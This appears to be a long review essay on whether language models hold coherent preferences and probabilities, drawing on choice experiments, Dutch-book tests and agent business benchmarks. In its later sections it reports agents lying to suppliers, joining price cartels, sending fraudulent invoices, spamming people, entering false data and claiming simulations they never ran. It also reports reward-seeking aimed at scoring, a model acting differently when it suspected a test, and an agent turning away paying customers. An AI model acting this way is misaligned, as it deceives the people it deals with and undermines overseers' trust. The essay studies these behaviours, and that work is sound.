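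If a model gives "A" a probability of 88 per cent and "B" 12 per cent, its scores for the two answers differ by about 2. The researchers interpreted this gap as a difference in utility. They could observe the scores directly in seven open-weight models. For five closed models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

The equation holds for every token a model produces, including its guess at the capital of France, so it is not evidence of preferences by itself. Interpreting it as such also requires assuming that the score of "A" reflects the value of the option labelled A, on the same scale in every menu. The researchers tested this assumption with investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). None of the twelve models reasoned before answering.

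All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, to a perfect 1. They did worse on a test that added a third portfolio, C, with a lower return and more risk than both A and B. C should be irrelevant, so adding it should not change the odds of choosing A over B. The test score is 2/(1 + s), where s is the factor by which those odds change in either direction. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

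A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, which can leave the model's choices almost unchanged. If the odds in favour of option A fall from 400 to 1 to about 26 to 1, the model still picks A nearly every time. The researchers likewise conclude that the order of preference is fairly stable while its strength is not. People often show the same effect.

The score also penalises sharp preferences. Gemma 4, which scored 0.122, changes its log odds by about 1.5 for each extra percentage point of expected return, while Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.920, changes them by only 0.04. The third portfolio shifted Gemma's comparison of A and B by the equivalent of roughly 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's by roughly 4. By that measure, Llama was less stable than Gemma, even though it had the best score.

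The researchers fitted a utility of the form

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation, and β the aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Take a portfolio that returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another that returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 25. A model prefers the safer one if its β is above 4/589, or about 0.0068. Gemma 4, at 0.004, would take the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3, at 0.011, the safer. An investor who delegates such a choice without stating a view on risk therefore gets a different portfolio depending on the developer.

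### Order effects and misleading averages

The same study offered twelve models a choice between two identical portfolios. Nine of them gave one label at least 95 per cent of the probability on average. This bias can decide the answer when two options are close in value. For the other tests, the researchers asked each question in both orders and halved the difference in log odds, which removes the effect of position if position always adds the same amount to the log odds.

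Moral choices suggest that the effect is sometimes more complicated. *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong was described in one sentence and came from one of seven categories, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Seven categories make 21 pairs, and each model compared them at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all.

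Thirty-six sets fitted a single ranking, far more than chance would produce, since random answers to 21 pairs form a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But a set could fit a ranking even if the model put barely more than half the probability on each favoured answer. Only eight sets had at least 90 per cent on the favoured answer every time, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed at all, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst category to the second least bad.

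Averaging concealed this. When the researchers pooled each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. A small example shows how pooling can create order:

| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
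| B worse than C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A worse than C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Each set contains a cycle, in opposite directions, yet the averages rank A as worst, then B, then C.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders. This is sensible for finding a lasting tendency beneath a fixed bias towards one position, but the average can be misleading for predicting how a model will answer a particular question in a particular order. The moral study is limited because all five models answered without reasoning first.

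### Forced answers and assigned roles

Almost all of these prompts allow only two answers, so they cannot directly show that a model has no ranking between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are complete, but a model that doesn't rank two outcomes still has to choose a letter. If it always chooses the first option, averaging over both orders of presentation gives each outcome 50 per cent, just as indifference would.

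The small-improvement test from the casino example could help tell the two apart. The ladders suit this test because they contain six improved or worsened versions of each outcome. An experimenter could look for pairs where the win rate stays near one half across several versions, then repeat the questions with "neither" allowed as an answer.

A prompt also determines the role in which a model chooses. A model can answer as a cautious accountant in one conversation and a gambler in the next, and there is no obvious reason why their choices should agree. Andrews therefore recommends assigning one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that batch. The assigned role may itself affect consistency, however. Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

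So a fitted utility function describes a model together with its prompt. This is enough to predict a booking program whose instructions never change, but it is weak evidence about what the underlying model values in general.

### From stated choices to actions

When a language model picks "global poverty declines" over "you receive a kayak", its choice brings about neither outcome. Wang and colleagues tried to give choices a consequence by making models do the tasks they picked. In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative jobs required equal lengths of output, models tended to pick the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

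Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated chance of a model picking such a question over an otherwise similar one was 14 per cent. Developers train assistants to be helpful and honest, so neither aversion is an obvious product of the training objective.

It is unclear whether doing a task is any burden to a model, but these experiments show that models sort tasks in a fairly regular way when they have to follow through on their choices. This is better evidence of how they behave at work than their preferences between imaginary events.

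Zhou and Ackerman asked whether such preferences motivate effort. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The outcome ranked high in the model's fitted utilities in one version and low in the other. Three language models then judged which piece of work was better, without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

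If the models were maximising the fitted utilities, they would try harder for outcomes they ranked higher. Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from this preference.

The models had room to improve, since a plain instruction to make a strong effort produced the better work in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also seem to have taken the sponsor into account, because work for sponsors with harmful causes won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. However, habits of refusing harmful requests could explain that poorer work, and the models may still have doubted that an essay could save lives.

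Even so, this is strong evidence against a simple version of the mechanistic claim, in which one utility function determines both what a model says it prefers and how hard it works. The fitted function predicts answers to questions about outcomes, but it did not predict the quality of the work.

### Axioms as a test and as a training signal

Andrews proposes finite-record tests for evaluating and training models. These tests need no human labels, and the experimenter can generate new budgets automatically. Most evaluations check a few selected properties, so a model that passes one may fail the next. Andrews's tests instead check a complete set of axioms. If a record satisfies GARP, some utility function fits it, and no further test of consistency on the same record could reject the model.

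The distance from consistency can also serve as a penalty in training. For purchases, it is 1 minus the CCEI, which would be 0.2 for the office program. Andrews constructs a similar index for choices under uncertainty, based on Echenique and Saito's theorem, and notes that apparently nobody has yet applied the theorem's test to a language model. A second model could search for budgets that expose contradictions. Training could also present the same problem in several wordings and penalise the model if its answer changes.

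Training can alter a model's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that after Llama 3.1 8B was trained towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, its choices closely matched them. A penalty for inconsistency doesn't target particular preferences, so a model could reduce it to zero by always dividing its budget equally, which satisfies GARP but ignores what the user needs. Andrews therefore proposes using such penalties alongside other training signals.

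A penalty based on Savage's theory would discourage a model from preferring known odds to unknown ones, but Andrews notes that some people may want that caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. Theories with weaker axioms permit it, including one in which the agent considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected utility.

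## Tests of whether language models hold consistent probabilities

Expected utility weights utilities by probabilities, so an agent with orderly preferences can still choose inconsistently if its probabilities break the rules of probability. Suppose the booking program gives the connection a 0.7 chance of holding and a 0.4 chance of failing, which add up to more than 1. With the original utilities, the connecting journey scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 78, just below the direct train's 80. Adding 100 to every utility should not change any choice, but it raises the connecting journey's score to 0.7 × 200 + 0.4 × 120 = 188 and the direct train's to 180, so the program switches to the connecting journey. Preference tests cannot detect this fault if every outcome they offer is certain to happen.

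### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities for a finite set of events are consistent with some probability distribution exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. De Finetti treated each probability as the price of a bet. The program above should pay up to 70p for a contract that pays £1 if the connection holds, and up to 40p for one that pays £1 if it fails. A trader who sells it both contracts at those prices collects £1.10 and pays back £1 whether or not the connection holds.

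Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the best Dutch book to measure incoherence. The trader may stake one unit in total, counting contracts bought and sold alike, and chooses the bets with the best worst case:

guaranteed profit = max over bets b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For the program, the trader sells half of each contract and makes 0.05.

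This number is also the smallest d such that moving each probability by at most d can make them all coherent. To see why, suppose the trader plays against an opponent who picks the outcome. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the trader does equally well if the opponent must first commit to a distribution over outcomes. The trader's best reply is then to put the whole unit on the event whose stated probability is furthest from that distribution, so the opponent picks the distribution that minimises the largest gap. The profit is zero only if some distribution leaves no gap, which is de Finetti's theorem.

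In an unusually incoherent case from the study, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. If contracts that pay 1 are priced at these probabilities, a trader can buy a third of a contract on each range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a contract on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the trader receives a third and pays out a third. Otherwise, no contract pays out. The trader keeps about 0.011 in every case.

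### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about 100 stock-days (one share on one date). Each model saw the share's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and gave probabilities for the next day's return. There were 14 possible events, each defined as the return falling in one of four ranges or in a combination of two or three of them. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

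GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, was the most coherent, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002. It beat newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may have affected the order. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, which is about what a model would score if the probabilities it gave an event and its opposite added up to 1.4.

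Accuracy varied much less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But a coherent forecast can still be wrong. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

The other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied about 95 per cent of all the answers. Its incoherence rose when the questions had more logical links. One comparison used sets of eight questions about two shares. Some sets included every joint event whose probability was needed to add up to that of a single-share event, while others included joint events but never enough to complete such a sum. The complete sets raised the profit by about 0.001, half the model's usual score.

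Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, in some cases raising incoherence tenfold. The model became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. The largest increases came from the user's uninformed guess of 70 per cent and from the user's optimism. Although optimism might be weak evidence about a share, it should shift all 14 probabilities together and leave them coherent. Relevant information had mixed effects. A table of how often past returns fell in each range reduced incoherence, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself increased it.

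Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, so the model could evidently make the probabilities add up when the events were presented together. These results concern only share returns, but earlier work found the same kind of fault elsewhere. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reported that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors.

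### Updating on evidence

A forecaster also needs to revise its probabilities sensibly when it gets new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the booking program assigns probability 0.8 to a line running normally and 0.2 to it being disrupted. The next train will be late with probability 0.1 on a normal line and 0.6 on a disrupted one. If it is late, the two products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the probability of disruption rises to 0.6.

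Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models update their probabilities correctly as they receive evidence within a conversation. In one task, the models played Twenty Questions. In another, they ran experiments to classify invented proteins, using rules that the prompt stated in full. Without written reasoning, all five models tested ended with a probability on the right answer at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct probabilities on the simpler protein problems.

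Harder protein problems required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent. A model that fails to update correctly may therefore lack computation more than an understanding of the rule.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, study a condition that can be checked without knowing the right answer. An agent's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by their likelihood. In the railway example, the next train has a 20 per cent chance of being late. The probability of disruption will rise to 0.6 if the train is late and fall to 0.1 if it is not. The average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, which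 is the current probability of disruption.

Now suppose the program overreacts to a late train and jumps to 0.9. Its current probability that the line is normal is still 0.8, but the average of its later ones is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. A trader who knows this can exploit it in three steps:

1. Sell the program a contract that pays £1 if the line is normal, for 80p.
2. Buy from it, for 74p, a promise to pay whatever it thinks that contract is worth after the next train.
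3. After the train, collect on the promise (10p or 90p) and use the money to buy an identical contract from the program.

The two contracts cancel, and the program has lost 6p whether or not the train was late.

Reason and colleagues prove how much a trader can take in this way from an agent that must always be able to cover the most it might owe. The largest certain loss, as a fraction of the agent's wealth, is

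D / (1 + D),

where D is the largest gap, for any event, between the agent's current probability and its average later one. Here D is 0.06, so the program can lose 5.7 per cent of its wealth. Since D cannot exceed 1, one update can never cost more than half. The proof assumes that the agent trades at exactly the prices it considers fair. If the program kept a margin of 2p on each of the three trades, the trader would gain nothing.

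Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", based on experiments with statistical models rather than chatbots. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets but much less coherent than some less accurate methods. Another test used eight approximate models to choose which data to collect next. Two formulas for making that choice, which always agree when a model is coherent, gave different answers in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. The harm from such a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was and had no correlation with how incoherent it was.

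Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a similar condition by having a language model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so on average the model's probabilities should stay where they started. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

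### Do separate sessions count as one agent?

A trader can profit from two people who assign different probabilities to the same event, by buying a bet from one and selling it to the other, even if both people are rational. If each session of a model is a separate agent, incoherence across sessions may be only this kind of disagreement. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate chats, almost every model broke a given rule of probability more than half the time. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

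But sessions of GPT-OSS-120B behaved more like copies of one forecaster, whose answers to different questions are inconsistent with one another, than like people with different opinions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, all five answers were identical in 95 per cent of cases. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) likewise finds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, although models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often do.

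In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measure how much a model's answers have in common across sessions. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then tried to explain all 16 answers about a case with a single number, which they interpreted as the model's belief. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some of the answers correctly predicted how the cases ranked on the others about 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

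They also had two models reason about each case several times, then sampled several answers from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities a model stated for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief inferred from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than decisions made after the same one. It is therefore reasonable to treat a model's sessions together when predicting what an average user will be told, but better to treat each session separately when predicting what an agent will do next in a task it has already reasoned about.

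A company that accepted bets at its model's prices would lose money across sessions, whether or not those sessions count as one agent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that training on text can itself make the prices inconsistent. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 60 per cent of the formal texts and 40 per cent of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of text would then give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal conversation and 0.4 in a casual one. These are correct forecasts of what the next author will write, but a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. A trader could therefore buy a £1 bet on the claim for 40p in a casual conversation and sell it for 60p in a formal one. More data of the same kind would not remove the gap.

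### Would training for coherence produce maximisers?

Andrews proposed using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty. Dragonevskiy tried this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, penalising it for whatever a trader could earn from its answers about a claim and its negation, or about the same claim in two formats. Incoherence on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. The failures included giving every claim a probability near one half, and giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but did not match the facts.

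Adding a penalty for inaccuracy largely solved this. Incoherence on negations fell to 0.0015, accuracy on facts was no worse than after ordinary training, and eight of ten runs met the stability standard. The method was less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model. Even before training, that model was almost completely confident in most of its answers, and this overconfidence partly explains its very low incoherence at that stage.

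A maximiser must act on its probabilities as well as state them, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models' decisions about which contracts to take were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported. According to Andrews, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) finds that stated probabilities do not fully explain models' choices. Smolin and Wilder found evidence that capability matters. They described the same decision as a bet, as a pair of costs for the two kinds of error, or as a probability above which to act. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet, while the strongest acted close to the correct threshold under every description.

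Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal workings of models that had to recommend one of three flights to a user after inferring the user's preferences from earlier choices. One copy of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights that users actually wanted. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent.

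The researchers then altered each copy's internal representation of the user's preferences. The first copy changed or kept its recommendation as the new belief required in 77 per cent of cases. The second did so in 52 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers also extracted each copy's beliefs and calculated the expected utilities themselves. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by 2 percentage points for the first copy and 9 for the second. The Bayesian training had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them in making recommendations.

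This goes beyond making answers more consistent, though Tsvilodub and colleagues do not call the resulting model a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The result also came from training on an expected-utility maximiser's decisions, whereas a penalty on stated probabilities does not directly train a model to use them and gives it no utility function. Even the flight recommender learned to serve the preferences it inferred in the user, so its training is not evidence that it acquired a goal of its own.

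## How agents behave over long tasks and in use

Tests of preferences and probabilities mostly ask for short answers, but an agent at work may take thousands of steps. An agent that gives consistent short answers could still lose track of its objective during a long task or start pursuing a different one.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Suppose two coding agents each have to write a program that passes two tests. One always passes the first test and fails the second. The other passes each test half the time. Both pass half their tests on average, but only the first fails the same test every time.

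Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to study how language models fail. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between an agent's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, an agent that passes a test with probability p has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, its failure rate. Over the two tests, each agent in the example has a total error of 1. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first agent, whose error is all bias, and 0.5 for the second. An agent that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score close to 0.

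Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on coding tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent they were, meaning that a larger share of their error came from variance between runs. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

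The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal before they could pursue it reliably.

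Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent usually cannot use this method to correct an email it has already sent or an order it has already placed.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is random. A model that pursues its goal almost perfectly counts as highly incoherent if its few tiny errors are nearly all random, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. In reply, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure and revised their blog summary. They still maintained that if a powerful model's errors are mostly variance, its departures from the intended goal are less likely to consistently serve another goal. They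 added that a deceptive model would show up as bias, but this is true only if the test includes the situations in which the model would misbehave.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment on reasoning length does not settle the paper's conclusion. Comparing runs on the same question helps, but it does not show whether long reasoning makes a model inconsistent or a model that is already confused reasons for longer.

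The measure also provides little evidence about an agent's goals. Bias includes lack of skill as well as wrong aims, since an agent that always fails the second test may be unable to pass it. Variance can occur even when the goal is fixed, because an agent that follows the exponential choice rule with a low inverse temperature makes scattered choices while keeping a single utility function. The results therefore count against precise maximisation more than against stable goals. They also compare separate runs, so they do not show whether an agent changes its aim partway through one.

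Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers. They expect consistent bias to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. This expectation fits the laboratory evidence of reward-seeking. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had directed much of their effort at the scoring.

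### A simulated year of business

Simulated businesses can test whether an agent sustains its performance within a single long run. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model operated a vending machine. Each step was simple, but performance often deteriorated over time.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for one year, starting with $500. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The instructions make the final bank balance the only measure of success, so they effectively supply a utility function.

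The balances below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The last column includes behaviour in a competitive version, where several agents run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
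| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

Each average covers only five or six runs. The margin of error for Opus 5 is about $2,100 either way, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

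The best models now keep working all year. Andon Labs notes that they use their tools at a steady rate and find good prices. The models have also improved quickly; Grok 4.3 finished with only $35. But even GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would make.

The models also differed in what they would do for money. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number, so poor memory does not explain this. Yet Opus 5.5 considered colluding with rivals about thirty times and never did. If it was only maximising its balance, it must have expected collusion to be unprofitable. It may instead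 have objected to collusion itself, but not to lying.

Some price agreements between AI models in a simulated vending competition did not last. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent that cared only about its own balance might well do the same.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, came only twelfth on the benchmark. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account of the run. Fable recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. When a supplier went out of business, Fable took this for a set-up. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

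This could be poor business judgement. The agent could also be trying to maximise its balance while believing that its suppliers are fake, or it could care more about how its conduct will look to an evaluator than about its balance. The final balance doesn't show which explanation is right. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the vending task to several sites, likewise notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Other successors simulate online shops and a supermarket, and some also track individual abilities or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

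### Shops with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, had instructions to generate profits but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

The second phase used Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes, so the profits reflect the surrounding software as well as the model's pursuit of profit.

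Anthropic also added a second Claude agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents drifted into long conversations about "eternal transcendence".

These failures have different causes. The agents nearly agreed to a contract for future delivery of onions because they didn't know that a US law of 1958 forbids such contracts. Their generosity looks more like the result of a competing aim, since they knew they were supposed to make money and could see their costs. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful led the models to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A utility function that values both profit and pleased customers would fit the concessions fairly well, but it would not explain the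 late-night conversations, which served neither aim.

Customers can also exploit an agent that is too trusting. *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Trials with newer models gave them more freedom. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned any revenue. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep, and Muse once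 slept for more than 40 hours.

Qwen seems to have pursued revenue persistently by terrible means. Sleep is harder to interpret, since an agent might sleep because it has given up on the goal or because it has correctly concluded that nothing it can do would make a profit.

The newest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules and results. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. They could advertise and take payments but could not contact strangers to sell to them. All fifteen businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models:

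| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

A business that spent nothing would have beaten all the agents. Astra came closest to that strategy, and Andon Labs attributes its win to a calculation that doing nothing was the most profitable choice. But Astra also turned away paying customers because it applied a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Turning them away fits caution or strict rule-following better than profit maximisation.

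Limited skill partly explains Fable's result, since 1.7 per cent of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical human-run business. Its heavy spending on advertising could also make sense for an agent seeking profit over a year, though it was costly over 77 hours. Fable had other limits on what it would do for profit. It refused to enter a false birth date on a form, whereas Gemini entered one twice.

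The sample is small. Losses ranged from $95 to $503 among Fable's businesses and from $18 to $254 among Astra's, so a few more days could easily change the ranking. Developers also replace their models within months, which makes it hard to collect a long record of any one.

To separate an agent's skill from its aims, researchers could measure each ability on its own, as Everitt and colleagues did with block-stacking, and calculate how much profit those abilities should allow. They could also change the objective. If an agent told to maximise sales advertised no more than one told to maximise profit, its advertising would probably reflect habit. Researchers also need to check an agent's instructions, which might explain what looks like a preference of its own. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded goods for staff, one user told their agent to buy itself a gift for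 under $5, and it wanted 19 ping-pong balls.

### Picking among offers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents for customers and agents for businesses search, negotiate and complete transactions. Leading models of the time came close to the best possible outcome only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

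Satisficing, or accepting the first adequate offer, could produce this pattern and would be sensible if waiting had drawbacks. But those drawbacks would not justify choosing the first offer when a better one had already arrived. Such a bias would resemble the order effects in choice experiments, except that here it would determine which business gets paid.

### Teams with a shared goal

Companies also split single jobs among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team balances goals the same way as one agent running the same model.

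In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The program therefore showed how they had traded safety against cost.

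Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour as a single agent was a good guide to how its teams would behave.

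Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was harming patients, and try to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4.

This suggests a connection, but the evidence may exaggerate it because the language model that identified the behaviours from transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

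Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification. In the sepsis task, the specification seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more.

Single agents and teams used the same model and had the same stated goals, but dividing the work changed the balance between safety and cost. A utility function fitted to one agent's choices would therefore have predicted the team's choices badly. Each coder may have done its assigned part well without abandoning a goal, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assignment can be sensible. They tested only Claude models, so the size of the effect in other developers' models is unknown.
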